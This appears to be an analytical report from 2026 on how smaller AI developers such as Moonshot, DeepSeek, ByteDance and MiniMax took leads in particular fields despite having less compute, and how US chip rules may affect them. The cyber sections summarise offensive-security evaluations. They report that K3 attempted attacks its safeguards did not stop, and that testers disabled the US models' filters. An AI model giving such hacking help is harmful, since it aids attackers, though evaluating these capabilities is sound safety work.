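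DeepSeek's training of V4 shows how a developer can concentrate on particular skills. According to NVIDIA's *deepseek ai deepseek v4 pro*, DeepSeek trained separate expert models for different subjects, using worked examples and reinforcement learning, and then distilled them into a single model. This lets a developer put more compute into one expert without retraining the others.

Z.ai, another Chinese developer, had led in a similar area a month earlier. On June 20, its GLM-5.2 took first place for single-attempt web pages on Design Arena, a different voting site, ahead of Fable 5, according to Gizmochina (2026). Two smaller developers thus overtook the leaders in web design within four weeks. This could mean that web design needs relatively little compute, or that the US companies had put less effort into it. Neither Moonshot nor Z.ai has published how much it spent on web design, so the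 evidence that they focused on it is indirect.

K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released in November, is stronger evidence that further training can repair a weakness. It is the same size as K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which it uses about 104 billion at a time. On Agent Arena, which rates models on long tasks for real users, K3 had scored −4.5% for reliability in running computer commands. K3.1 Pro scored +7.9%, the best result of any open-weight model, according to 凤凰网's *月之暗面开源Kimi K3.1 Pro，登顶Agent Arena开放权重模型榜* (2026). Moonshot made this improvement in under four months, but K3.1 Pro still ranked 13th overall.

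### Distillation and filters

The Decoder's alternative explanation is that Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's output, which lacked advanced hacking because Claude's filters blocked it. The two institutes turned these filters off when they tested the US models, so they measured skills that an outside customer could hardly have copied. K3's complete failure at the last stage of ExploitBench fits this explanation.

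But K3 does know a lot about hacking. Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI, ran it on three sets of tasks in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. K3 did well on self-contained problems, including browser exploitation, forged certificates and attacks on encryption. It was also the first open-weight model to solve any of Irregular's longer attack scenarios. On open-ended research into real targets, it made progress but completed nothing. Irregular concludes that K3 is limited more by poor reliability over long tasks than by gaps in basic knowledge. If missing examples were the main problem, K3 should also have struggled with many of the shorter tasks.

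Filters also can't explain large gaps in harmless subjects, which Anthropic and OpenAI have no reason to block. V4 and GLM-5.2 were far behind GPT-5.5 at rewriting programs in another language, and V4 was far behind on abstract puzzles. Distillation could still have contributed to K3's general level, and the filters may have made the last stage of an attack especially hard to learn.

Distillation alone does not explain the front-end lead either. Anastasios Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, told The Information that K3 was the first real sign that Chinese labs "might actually just be really good at developing models". Arena benefits from interest in its rankings, but his inference is consistent with the limits of imitation described earlier.

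Publicly available US models refuse many hacking requests, while K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Someone without special access might therefore get more help with hacking from K3 than from a more capable US model.

### Scale and long tasks

If compute matters most for long tasks, smaller developers should be further behind on them than on short ones. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tests this within a single subject. On 70 self-contained hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 was about as good as the best models from four months earlier, at every level of difficulty. On the 32-step network attack, it was nearly seven months behind. V4 was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the long one it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best hacking model even at release.

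Small errors compound, as described in the first section, and this can produce much of the pattern. K3 completed the network attack in one of ten attempts, while the best US models completed it in six or seven. If every step were equally hard and a single failure ended the attempt, K3 would need to succeed at 93% of steps and the US models at nearly 99%. In real attempts, however, models can retry, and some steps are much harder than others. K3 reached step 17 on average, further than this calculation predicts.

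Practice on long tasks also takes a lot of compute. A single attempt at the network attack can use 100 million tokens, enough to generate about 20,000 of the worked answers that DeepSeek used to distill R1, which averaged about 5,000 tokens each. A developer with few chips can therefore give its models far less practice on long tasks, even if a program can check the results automatically. A compute gap could plausibly lead to a gap in performance on long tasks this way, but no developer has published the spending figures that would confirm it.

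The British data can't confirm it either. UK AISI treats the long-task result as weaker evidence because it comes from only a few simulated networks. When a model gets stuck, the testers also can't tell whether it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan. K3.1 Pro's improvement suggests some of the unreliability comes from training choices rather than a shortage of compute.

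### Where the gaps are large

CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 cover enough subjects to compare these possibilities. GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap OpenAI model, is a useful comparison because its overall score was close to V4 Pro's.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (average of three public tests) | 98% | 92% | 96% | 97% |
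| Graduate science questions (GPQA, public) | 96% | 87% | 90% | 91% |
| Harder science problems (FrontierScience, public) | 79% | 74% | 74% | 75% |
| Fixing bugs (SWE-Bench Verified, public) | 81% | 73% | 74% | 75% |
| Rewriting programs (PortBench, private) | 78% | 41% | 44% | 42% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 79% | – | 46% | – |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive, public) | 71% | 32% | 32% | 39% |

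The small gaps in mathematics are partly a ceiling effect. Each of the three tests has between 30 and 58 school-level problems, so a difference of two or three points can come from a single problem. Scores were 5 to 10% lower without the Z.ai prompt that CAISI used, a larger difference than the gaps between these top models. The results show that V4 and GLM-5.2 are very good at school competition problems, but not whether they match GPT-5.5 in harder mathematics.

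A checkable answer doesn't reliably mean a small gap. Answers can be checked in mathematics, where the gap is small, but also in the tests with the largest gaps. PortBench runs hidden tests on the rewritten program, and a hacking puzzle has a definite solution. Checkable answers make practice possible, but a developer also needs enough compute for that practice. Attempting a short mathematics problem thousands of times takes much less compute than attempting a large programming task as often.

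Gaps tend to be larger on private tests than on public ones, as the previous section showed. But the hacking puzzles are public, and V4's score on them was less than half of GPT-5.5's. Familiarity with public questions may raise V4's and GLM-5.2's scores on some tests without being the main cause of the pattern.

Knowledge seems to matter less among these models than it did among small ones. Zhang and colleagues found that pre-training compute limits scores on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, more than it limits scores in mathematics. Yet GLM-5.2 scored 91% on GPQA, level with Claude Opus 4.8. A developer that can afford a large model may be able to store enough facts in it to compete on such questions. But GPQA covers only biology, chemistry and physics, so it is weak evidence about rarer knowledge.

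Task length fits the gaps better, since PortBench and the hacking puzzles require many actions in a row. But V4 was 33 points behind on ARC-AGI-2, which consists of short visual puzzles. Those puzzles are hard to prepare for because each one has a new rule. Long tasks and unfamiliar tasks both seem to go with large gaps, but seven rows are too few to separate their effects.

Much of V4's unevenness may reflect its lower overall ability, which shows most on difficult tasks. OpenAI's cheaper model, GPT-5.4 mini, also shows small gaps on easier tests and large ones on harder tests, even though OpenAI is neither short of compute nor dependent on another company's filtered output. GPT-5.4 mini had almost the same results as V4 on the hacking puzzles, PortBench and bug fixing, and did worse in mathematics. Only V4's advantage over GPT-5.4 mini in mathematics looks like a specialty.

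Scores on the same tests also differ widely among rich developers. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 46% of the hacking puzzles and 60% of PortBench, while GPT-5.5 solved 71% and 78%. Opus 4.6 was only about two months older, and Anthropic was not ten times poorer than OpenAI, so a large gap on one test is weak evidence of a large compute gap.

### Votes and finished tasks

K3's lead in front-end coding and GLM-5.2's lead in single-attempt web pages are both based on people's preferences, while the government evaluations count completed tasks. These two methods can give very different results for the same model. GLM-5.2 beat Opus 4.6 in Design Arena's June votes on web pages, but on PortBench it scored 42% and Opus 4.6 scored about 60%.

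On Arena's web board, users compare two websites that anonymous models have built from the same request. According to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*, users see the sites even when the code contains errors. They can easily judge the layout and try a few buttons, but they are less likely to notice a security hole or code that will be hard to maintain. Appearance matters in web design, so K3's win is evidence of a useful skill, but it is much weaker evidence of skill in software engineering.

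Agent Arena measures both user satisfaction and task success, and K3.1 Pro improved on K3 mainly in satisfaction. The score for praise against complaints rose from 1.3% for K3 to 7.7% for K3.1 Pro, while the score for tasks that users explicitly confirmed as complete rose only from 3.8% to 3.9%. The second score could miss some progress, because users may often leave without confirming anything.

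This also affects how to interpret the crowding that Raman and colleagues found. Voters may have trouble telling two good answers apart, especially on everyday requests, so ratings can converge even when models still differ on long or difficult tasks. A smaller developer can benefit from that convergence. On OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, 70% of usage went to models within 150 Arena points of the leader. A model 150 points behind loses about 70% of its comparisons with the leader, so many customers evidently accept a model that isn't the best.

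First place is harder to keep. On November 23, Claude Opus 5.5 led Arena's (2026) ranking for web designs based on a reference. The highest-ranked Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, was tenth, and no Moonshot model was in the top 15. This ranking covers only one category of web development, so it doesn't show when K3's lead on the wider board ended. But Moonshot had no lasting lead in this category, even though it had continued to work on coding.

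## Case histories of targeted leads

Rankings can show that a smaller developer leads in some field, but not how it got there. Following individual developers over time helps explain this by showing where they put their resources while larger rivals focused on other areas.

### Seedance takes the lead in video

ByteDance launched Seedance 2.0 in China in February 2026. The model generates video and matching sound together. ByteDance has more compute than any other Chinese developer but only about a fifth as much as OpenAI.

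Seedance 2.0 had a large effect on the text-to-video rankings. On 6 March, Arena (2026) ranked Google first with a rating of 1,381 and ByteDance's best entry 13th with 1,255, presumably because Seedance 2.0 was not yet on the leaderboard. By 12 May, Arena (2026) ranked ByteDance first with 1,457, Alibaba second with 1,435, Google third with 1,372 and OpenAI fourth with 1,368. By the usual formula for converting ratings to win rates, voters would choose ByteDance's clip over Google's 62% of the time and over Alibaba's 53% of the time.

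ByteDance was the sole leader only briefly. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports that Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 appeared in early April and soon led three of four video categories at Artificial Analysis, which runs a similar vote. Those rankings may overstate the quality of the version Alibaba sells. *Seedance宇宙，和它的裂痕* (黄 and 樊, 2026) cites an industry source who said the ranked version used many more computing steps per clip than the one customers could buy, but nobody has confirmed this.

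The table tracks votes on video with sound. The late spring figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*. The July figures come from Hedra (2026), a video company that copied that month's ratings. The August and October figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* and *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*.

| 2026 | Task | ByteDance's best | Best rival |
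|---|---|---|---|
| Late spring | Text to video | 1,211 | 1,211 (Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0) |
| July | Text to video | 1,225 | 1,240 (Google's Gemini Omni Flash) |
| August | Image to video | 1,191 | 1,184 (MiniMax's H3) |
| October | Image to video | 1,138 | 1,140 (MiniMax's H3) |

The scale changed between August and October, so only the gaps within each row are meaningful. In late spring the best American model was more than 100 points behind. By October seven models, including ones from Google and the German startup Black Forest Labs, were within 19 points of one another, too close to rank from the votes.

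Customers were slower to switch from Seedance. DoNews' *面对Seedance 2.5的野心，可灵如何选择应对？* (2026) cites one count in which Seedance had over 80% of spending on video models in early July. In September, people in the industry still considered it the best model for realistic people, complex movement and reliability, according to 钛媒体's *AI短剧市场见顶，Seedance开始降价*. Overall, ByteDance was alone in first place in the votes for about two months and stayed level with or ahead of every American model for about five. Its lead lasted at least seven months in the hardest scenes, which matter most to film producers.

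### Why ByteDance led

Investment is the best-supported explanation. People close to the team told 黄 and 樊 that Seedance 2.0 has 296 billion parameters, which would make it the largest mixture-of-experts model in video. They also said that the team had plenty of people, chips and data, and that a single researcher could try several post-training methods at once. These claims rest on anonymous sources, and ByteDance hasn't disclosed the model's size.

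One person who works on video models estimated that Seedance 2.0 used its chips at about 10% of their theoretical speed, whereas developers of large language models often reach 30 to 40%. If that is right, ByteDance had enough compute to waste a lot of it finding out what worked, rather than having to economize. It had less compute than OpenAI or Google overall but may well have used more than either of them on video.

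A rough calculation suggests that this was feasible. OpenAI was losing about $1 million a day on its video service, Sora, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. Over a year that comes to about 2% of what OpenAI spent on compute in 2025. A company with a fifth of OpenAI's compute could match such a share by giving video 10% of its own. The figure covers the running of Sora and not the research behind it, so the true threshold was higher. (DoNews cites an estimate of $15 million a day. That would have been a third of OpenAI's compute budget in 2025, which is hard to believe.)

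ByteDance also owns Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, which has an enormous library of video, but the team reportedly didn't train directly on ordinary Douyin clips. It bought high-quality film and television footage, which staff and language models broke down into scripts, shots and movements. 黄 and 樊 think Douyin helped indirectly, because ByteDance already had systems for sorting video and years of data on what viewers liked. Douyin's user agreement may also permit more than the team admits to.

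Owning a video platform can't be enough to lead in video generation, since Google owns YouTube and still fell behind. Kuaishou, Douyin's main Chinese rival, makes the Kling models, and its best model was 112 points behind ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 in late spring. MiniMax later caught up without a comparable platform. ByteDance's data probably helped, but mostly because the company also paid to prepare it.

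Looser copyright practice is harder to assess because ByteDance doesn't say what it trained on. Soon after the Chinese launch, a clip with the likenesses of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt led six Hollywood studios to demand that ByteDance stop training on their material. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that OpenAI, by contrast, had agreed to license more than 200 characters from Disney. The two companies differed less than this suggests, since Sora also drew complaints over videos of public figures. A developer at another company told 黄 and 樊 that everyone in the industry, including the developer's own company, uses popular short videos and films. If so, loose practice could help explain why Chinese companies did well as a group but not why ByteDance was ahead of the others. It also wasn't necessary for a lead, unless Google had become equally lax by the time its Gemini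 Omni Flash moved ahead in July.

The lead predated OpenAI's withdrawal. OpenAI announced the end of Sora on 24 March, several weeks after Seedance 2.0 launched. By then, its best video model already ranked 19th at Artificial Analysis. Asia Society's *Cinematic Sovereignty* notes that Chinese models had been at or near the top of those rankings for a couple of years.

The withdrawal did make ByteDance's lead easier to keep. OpenAI moved Sora's chips to a new model for coding and business products and canceled a proposed video model. Its head of applications told employees to pause all "side quests", according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). A Chinese brokerage cited by DoNews saw the same shift across American companies and thought Google's updates to its Veo video models had also slowed. Google returned in May with Gemini Omni Flash, and two months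 later it was ahead in text-to-video. This suggests that ByteDance's lead depended partly on American companies' priorities.

### MiniMax's H3

MiniMax released its video model H3 on 31 July, the same day as ByteDance's Seedance 2.5. MiniMax's compute budget in 2025 was less than a tenth of Anthropic's, so it was also far smaller than ByteDance's. H3 has 33 billion parameters, according to *Sol-H3* (2026), a technical report on running it faster. That is about a ninth of Seedance 2.0's reported size, though Seedance uses only some of its parameters at a time.

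Within days H3 ranked first on Arena's image-to-video board, according to 钛媒体's *MiniMax H3 登顶开源社区第一*, and first at Artificial Analysis for editing video with sound, according to 智东西's *又一国产模型重磅开源* (2026). In text-to-video it was three points behind Google's model and ahead of Seedance 2.0, according to invideo's *Best AI Video Model in August 2026* (2026). In October, 快科技's *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026) reported that H3 had also won an image-to-video test by SuperCLUE, a Chinese evaluation group, with 71.5 points against 64.6 for Seedance 2.5. SuperCLUE gave zero for every task a model couldn't complete, including tasks blocked by the model's own content rules. Seedance therefore lost points because of ByteDance's restrictions on real faces, so the gap doesn't only reflect video quality.

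Seedance 2.5 could still do things that H3 couldn't. It makes clips of up to 30 seconds and accepts 50 reference images, videos and sounds at once, according to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). H3's clips are limited to 15 seconds. One director estimated that H3 was only 70% as capable in complicated story scenes. Another found H3 equal to Seedance 2.0 for animation and games, at half the cost or less.

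MiniMax opened H3's weights because it had few other options. In mid-July it asked companies whether they would pay for H3 as a closed service, and they said it couldn't compete with Seedance that way. ByteDance had put Seedance into its own video apps and signed up business customers for a year at a time. So on 3 August MiniMax let anyone download the basic model, but not the parts that interpret complicated reference material or produce the sharpest video. Other companies then improved the model, including fal.ai, which cut the time to generate a five-second clip to under three seconds.

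A person close to ByteDance told 钛媒体 that H3 had taken about 20% of customers, mostly smaller ones such as advertisers and animators. Resellers soon began offering Seedance 2.0 at up to 45% off. MiniMax had made a good enough alternative, though it hadn't beaten ByteDance at the hardest work. In October, Seedance 2.5 cost $34 per minute of video and H3 less than $5, although voters couldn't reliably tell which was better. Demand for AI-made short dramas had also peaked by then, so the discounts weren't all due to H3.

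### Anthropic and coding

Anthropic led in coding, a field that its rivals also cared about. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about two thirds as much compute as OpenAI and three quarters as much as Google DeepMind. The gap was probably wider in 2024, when OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute and Anthropic's annualized revenue reached only about $1 billion by year-end.

Anthropic released no image or video generators in those years, while OpenAI and Google built both. Anthropic's customers also pushed it towards programming. By March 2025 about 80% of its revenue came from companies building on its models, many of them makers of coding tools such as Cursor, according to Sacra's *OpenAI Redirects GPUs Toward Codex*. Its own tool, Claude Code, was earning $400 million a year by July.

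Scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software bugs, give a rough record of the lead. Developers published these scores themselves for models available at the time. The scores exclude results that used extra attempts, which some developers also reported.

| 2025 | Best Claude model | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| February | 62.3% | 49.3% (OpenAI's o3-mini) |
| May | 72.7% | 72.1% (OpenAI's codex-1) |
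| August | 74.5% | 74.9% (OpenAI's GPT-5) |
| November | 80.9% | 77.9% (OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) |

Anthropic had already taken first place in October 2024 with 49%. OpenAI's o3 overtook it for five weeks in spring 2025, and in May and August the two companies were effectively tied. The test has 500 problems and each developer used its own setup, so a difference of less than a point means little. Anthropic led clearly for about six months and then traded first place with OpenAI, though it was usually slightly ahead.

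OpenAI eventually copied the strategy. When it dropped Sora in March 2026, it said it wanted "disciplined focus" in its use of compute, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI cuts Sora with $1M-a-day costs to free up resources* (2026). By that summer, Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher than GPT-5.5 at fixing bugs in the US government's tests, but well below it at rewriting whole programs.

Anthropic's temporary lead in coding had a lasting effect because coding brought in much of the revenue that paid for more chips. By the end of 2026, the company had about as much compute as OpenAI. This is the best example of a targeted lead helping a developer catch up overall. But Anthropic was behind by about 1.5-fold in compute in 2025, or perhaps a few-fold in 2024, and investors had already given it billions of dollars, so its case isn't evidence that a company with a tenth of the leader's compute could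 do the same.

### DeepSeek's cheaper methods

DeepSeek has about a tenth of the compute of ByteDance's Seed division by the 2026 estimates, though the gap may have been different in 2024, when it published MLA and GRPO. Its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips by mid-2022. Only four other Chinese companies had that many, all of them large technology firms, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. DeepSeek therefore had a lot of compute for a startup, though little compared with ByteDance. It also inherited engineers who had spent years making trading systems faster.

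MLA (multi-head latent attention) saves memory when a model runs. As the model writes, it keeps numbers called keys and values for every earlier token, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. In an ordinary design with 128 attention heads and 128 numbers per head, each layer keeps

2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token.

For each token in each layer, MLA stores a compressed list of 512 numbers, plus 64 that record the token's position, and computes the rest when needed. At two bytes per number, storing these for a text of 100,000 tokens across DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers takes about 7 gigabytes instead of 400. For comparison, an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory.

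The comparison with 400 gigabytes overstates MLA's advantage, because other developers had already stopped using the ordinary design. Meta's larger Llama models used an earlier Google method in which several heads share the same keys and values. With eight shared sets, a model stores 2,048 numbers per layer, about 3.6 times as many as with MLA.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) makes reinforcement learning cheaper. The standard method trained a second model, often as large as the first, to predict how well each answer would score. GRPO instead has the model answer the same question several times and compares each answer with the others:

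advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight answers are right and receive a reward of 1, while the rest receive 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answers get an advantage of +1.7 and the wrong ones −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. This calculation needs no second model. In DeepSeek's own test in early 2024, GRPO raised a small model's score on competition mathematics from 46.8% to 51.7%.

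Limited hardware seems to have shaped some of this research. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which had slower connections between chips than the H100, and many of its improvements address exactly that limitation. CSIS considers the innovations genuine because Western researchers reproduced them. It adds that American companies had already found some of them without disclosing it and quickly began adapting others.

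DeepSeek therefore led in published methods, but its products were never far ahead of its rivals'. At the start of 2025 its models were about as good as the best American models of mid-2024. A year later its V3.2 model nearly matched GPT-5 on difficult reasoning, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, which credits a new attention method but says distillation may also have helped. MLA also helped one of DeepSeek's closest competitors, Moonshot, which used it in Kimi K2. DeepSeek's efficiency helped it stay close to the frontier, but because it published everything, it did not gain a field in which it alone led.

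### Predicting the structure of molecules

In biology, small groups have come closer to matching a much larger developer. In May 2024, Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins fit together with drugs, DNA and other molecules. At first, outsiders could use it only through a website that limited the number of predictions and banned commercial work, so drug companies had good reason to want an alternative.

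Chai Discovery, a startup that had raised about $30 million, released Chai-1 four months later. It reported training the model on 128 A100 chips for about 30 days, which would cost under $200,000 at $2 per chip-hour. On PoseBusters, a set of 428 known structures of proteins with small molecules, Chai-1 got 77% right and AlphaFold 3 got 76%. A one-point difference on so few structures could easily be due to chance, and Chai Discovery tested its own model, so the result supports only a claim that the two models performed equally well.

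Researchers at MIT followed in November 2024 with Boltz-1, which they made free for any use. They estimated that AlphaFold 3 had taken about four times as much computing time to train as Boltz-1. Boltz-1 performed about as well as Chai-1 on most of their tests. Like the academics who had earlier replicated AlphaFold 2, the groups knew the problem could be solved, and this time DeepMind had also published a detailed description of AlphaFold 3's design.

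Boltz-2, from 2025, has a better claim to a targeted lead. It also predicts how strongly a drug will bind to a protein, which AlphaFold 3 doesn't do. Its developers reported that it approached the accuracy of physics simulations with a thousandth of the compute, and that it would have beaten every entry in a recent blind contest. They ran that comparison after the contest, when the answers already existed, so it is weaker evidence than a win. Recursion, a drug company with its own supercomputer, also helped them with compute.

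Boltz led only among public models. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs announced an unreleased system. In the company's own tests, it more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of proteins and drugs and predicted binding strength better than the simulations. If those results hold, Boltz-2's lead lasted about eight months at most. Outsiders can't check the results because Isomorphic keeps the system for its own drug research.

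Compute matters less here than in language models, mainly because the data are limited. The known structures are in a public database that every group can download, and even the best models train in a few weeks on a few hundred chips. Nobody can yet make use of a much larger training run, so Google's vast data centers are little help.

### Large budgets that brought no lasting lead

Meta had about a million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly as much compute as Anthropic, but its Llama 4 models disappointed. When Meta released them in April 2025, a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation and didn't release took second place on Arena. The version people could download ranked around 32nd. Brookings notes that Alibaba's Qwen models have since overtaken Llama in popularity among developers who build on open weights.

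Maverick wasn't a big training run, however. Meta said it used 17 billion parameters per token and trained on about 22 trillion tokens, which makes roughly 2 × 10^24 operations by the usual formula, slightly less than DeepSeek-V3. The large run was Behemoth, over 20 times the size, which Meta used to help train the smaller models and then postponed releasing. Llama 4 is therefore a poor test of whether compute improves a model, but it does show that a company can own the chips and still fail to make a good product with them.

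xAI really did build large models. Its Grok 3 went straight to first place on Arena in February 2025, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed it in late March. Grok 4 followed in July and scored 15.9% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, almost twice the previous best. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 5 × 10^26 operations, more than seven times its speculative figure for GPT-5. Even so, GPT-5 roughly matched or beat it on most broad measures a month later.

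xAI did gain something from the compute, but far less than it should have from a run seven times larger. It also had the least compute of the five big American developers, about a third of OpenAI's, and probably put an unusually large share of its chips into final runs. If a run's efficiency comes from experiments, as the other developers' spending suggests, this was an inefficient way to compete.

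### What the leads had in common

None of these developers clearly took a lasting lead in a field while a rival spent ten times as much on it. ByteDance probably outspent the Americans on video. Anthropic had more than half as much compute as OpenAI and fewer other projects. The biology groups chose a problem where nobody could usefully spend much more. H3 comes closest to being an exception, but its lead over Seedance is within the margin of error.

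The leader's choices mattered nearly as much. OpenAI was giving up on video when ByteDance took the lead, and DeepMind had left binding strength out of AlphaFold 3. In fields the larger companies already cared about, such as coding, they caught up within about half a year. This fits the budget models, in which a follower does best where the leader spends little. It also means a follower's success depends on decisions it can't control.

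These histories support focus less than any other condition, even though every winner had it. Suppose 20 companies each concentrate on one capability, and each has a one-in-ten chance of taking the lead. On average two will succeed, and anyone who studies those two will find intense focus. The other 18 will have been just as focused, but most will have produced no famous model, and few people will write their histories.

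Video is unusual in that some of the specialists that fell behind are on record. Arena's leaderboard of 12 May included PixVerse, Runway, Luma, Pika and Genmo, startups that mainly make video models. PixVerse ranked highest of them at 17th, behind ByteDance, Alibaba, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which held all of the first 16 places. Concentrating on video hadn't been enough to put the specialists ahead, at least on that leaderboard on that day, though Runway had ranked first for silent video at Artificial Analysis as recently as December 2025.

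In March 2026, MiniMax would have counted as a failure too. It had put about 40% of its 2025 final-run compute into video, and its best entry on Arena's leaderboard was 21st. Five months later, MiniMax produced H3 with the same strategy. The records also leave out projects that companies stopped before release. OpenAI's canceled video model became public only because reporters follow OpenAI closely, and few reporters would notice if a startup canceled one.

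## Forecasts and insiders' judgements

Researchers inside a laboratory know which projects it canceled and how long they wait for chips. In January 2026, researchers from Alibaba, Tencent and leading Chinese startups spoke at AGI-Next, a summit at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the US leaders within three to five years at under 20%, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). One of them thought even that might be "highly optimistic".

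Lin Junyang, technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models at the time, said US laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much compute. The lower figure agrees with Pilz and Khan's averages. The upper figure is twice the widest gap they estimate, which is fiftyfold, between OpenAI and DeepSeek.

Lin may have had research compute in mind, because he also said that meeting daily demand took up the vast majority of Chinese developers' compute. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and spends 80% of it on serving users, while the leader spends half. The leader then has 25 times as much compute left for research. A follower could serve fewer users to protect its research, but Alibaba apparently hadn't done so.

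Tang Jie, chief scientist of Z.ai, thought the gap might be widening because US companies were holding back many of their models. Later evidence partly supports this. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview the month after he said this, and the gap in points between released models kept growing until May, though the lag in months hardly changed.

Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, was more hopeful, saying that the world's leading AI company in three to five years could be Chinese, as had happened in electric vehicles. Yao's conditions were better chipmaking, wider use of AI by businesses, and more money for basic research. This view is compatible with the other forecasts, since an outcome with a 15% chance could still happen. Yao said Chinese developers were experts at getting the most out of a few chips but were too averse to risk "to define the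 next paradigm". Lin named a different obstacle. Yao's matters for leapfrogging because a developer that only refines the leader's methods has little chance of passing it. The comparison with electric vehicles is weaker, since Chinese carmakers could get all the batteries they needed, while Chinese AI developers are short of chips.

These speakers knew their own laboratories well but could only guess at unreleased American work. They also had a reason to sound pessimistic, because talk of a chip shortage supports requests for chips and funding. They spoke before Kimi K3's success in July and the US restrictions of November, two events that should move the odds in opposite directions.

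### The rule on rented chips

Until late 2026, US export controls covered the sale of advanced chips but not their remote use. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it couldn't buy. The Commerce Department's export control bureau says a rule that took effect on November 19 is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

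The rule works by controlling the chips inside those data centers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone exporting or transferring advanced US chips, anywhere in the world, now needs a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies or their foreign subsidiaries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, at one site or across several linked ones. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.

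An H100 is rated at about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Those chips would need about seven months to complete a training run the size of Kimi K2.5's at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed. The Southeast Asian cluster that SemiAnalysis expected ByteDance to use is about 800 times the threshold.

Data centers that were already over the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States.

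Large training runs should be affected most, because they need thousands of linked chips. Chinese companies could still run small experiments and serve some users from scattered sites that each stay under the threshold. The threat of future restrictions is also presumably a bigger worry for data center operators that want to expand than for those that already have all their chips.

Much depends on how many licenses the government grants. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group considers two courses, a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement, and thinks a middle path is more likely than either.

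### Later releases and a longer lag

Moonshot is especially exposed. It rents the compute it trains on and prefers overseas providers, as Faisal reports in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (2026). Moonshot expects that losing all overseas compute would lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more, according to unnamed people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

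A longer interval between releases increases the lag even if each release gets as close to the frontier as before. K3 was about five months behind when it came out. If Moonshot released an equally competitive model every six months, its lag would grow from 5 months to 11 before each new release, and average 8. With one model a year, it would grow to 17 and average 11. Updates such as K3.1 Pro reduce these figures. China's overall lag would grow less, since other Chinese developers release models in between.

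Z.ai has already missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One of the people who spoke to The Business Times blamed the delay partly on American companies' improving defenses against distillation, and said the new rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule can't have caused much of the original delay, because it was only days old.

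Journalists and analysts quickly turned such reports into forecasts. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* describes a threat from both the government and American competitors. Ahmed forecasts a lag of up to nine months, and Michael Parekh's *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026) predicts that the lag will grow to nine months, from between three and six. These two forecasts appeared within two days of each other and respond to the same events, so they are hardly independent estimates.

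Gan's equation gives a rough idea of which restriction matters more. By Pilz and Khan's figures, losing all rented foreign compute would widen the national compute gap from about 8-fold to 11-fold. The table shows the lag a follower would eventually settle at. With a spillover rate of 10%, the equation roughly reproduces the lags measured in 2026.

| Share of the capability gap that spillovers close each month | Lag with rentals (8-fold gap) | Lag without rentals (11-fold gap) |
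|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.7 months | 5.1 months |
| 5% | 7.4 months | 8.1 months |
| None | 18 months | 21 months |

Losing the rentals alone adds less than half a month to the lag, while halving the spillovers adds almost three. Together they bring the lag to eight months, close to the forecasts of nine. Nobody knows whether blocking distillation would halve spillovers, since followers also learn from published research and from people who change jobs. The equation probably understates the damage from lost rentals, because it counts all compute equally and the rented clusters include some of the few places where a Chinese company can do a very large training run.

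### Anthropic's two scenarios

In May 2026, six months before the rule, Anthropic published a more ambitious forecast, *2028* (2026), which describes two possible versions of that year. In the first, the US government has closed off smuggling and foreign rentals and made distillation much harder. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the lead is growing. In the second, the loopholes remain and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

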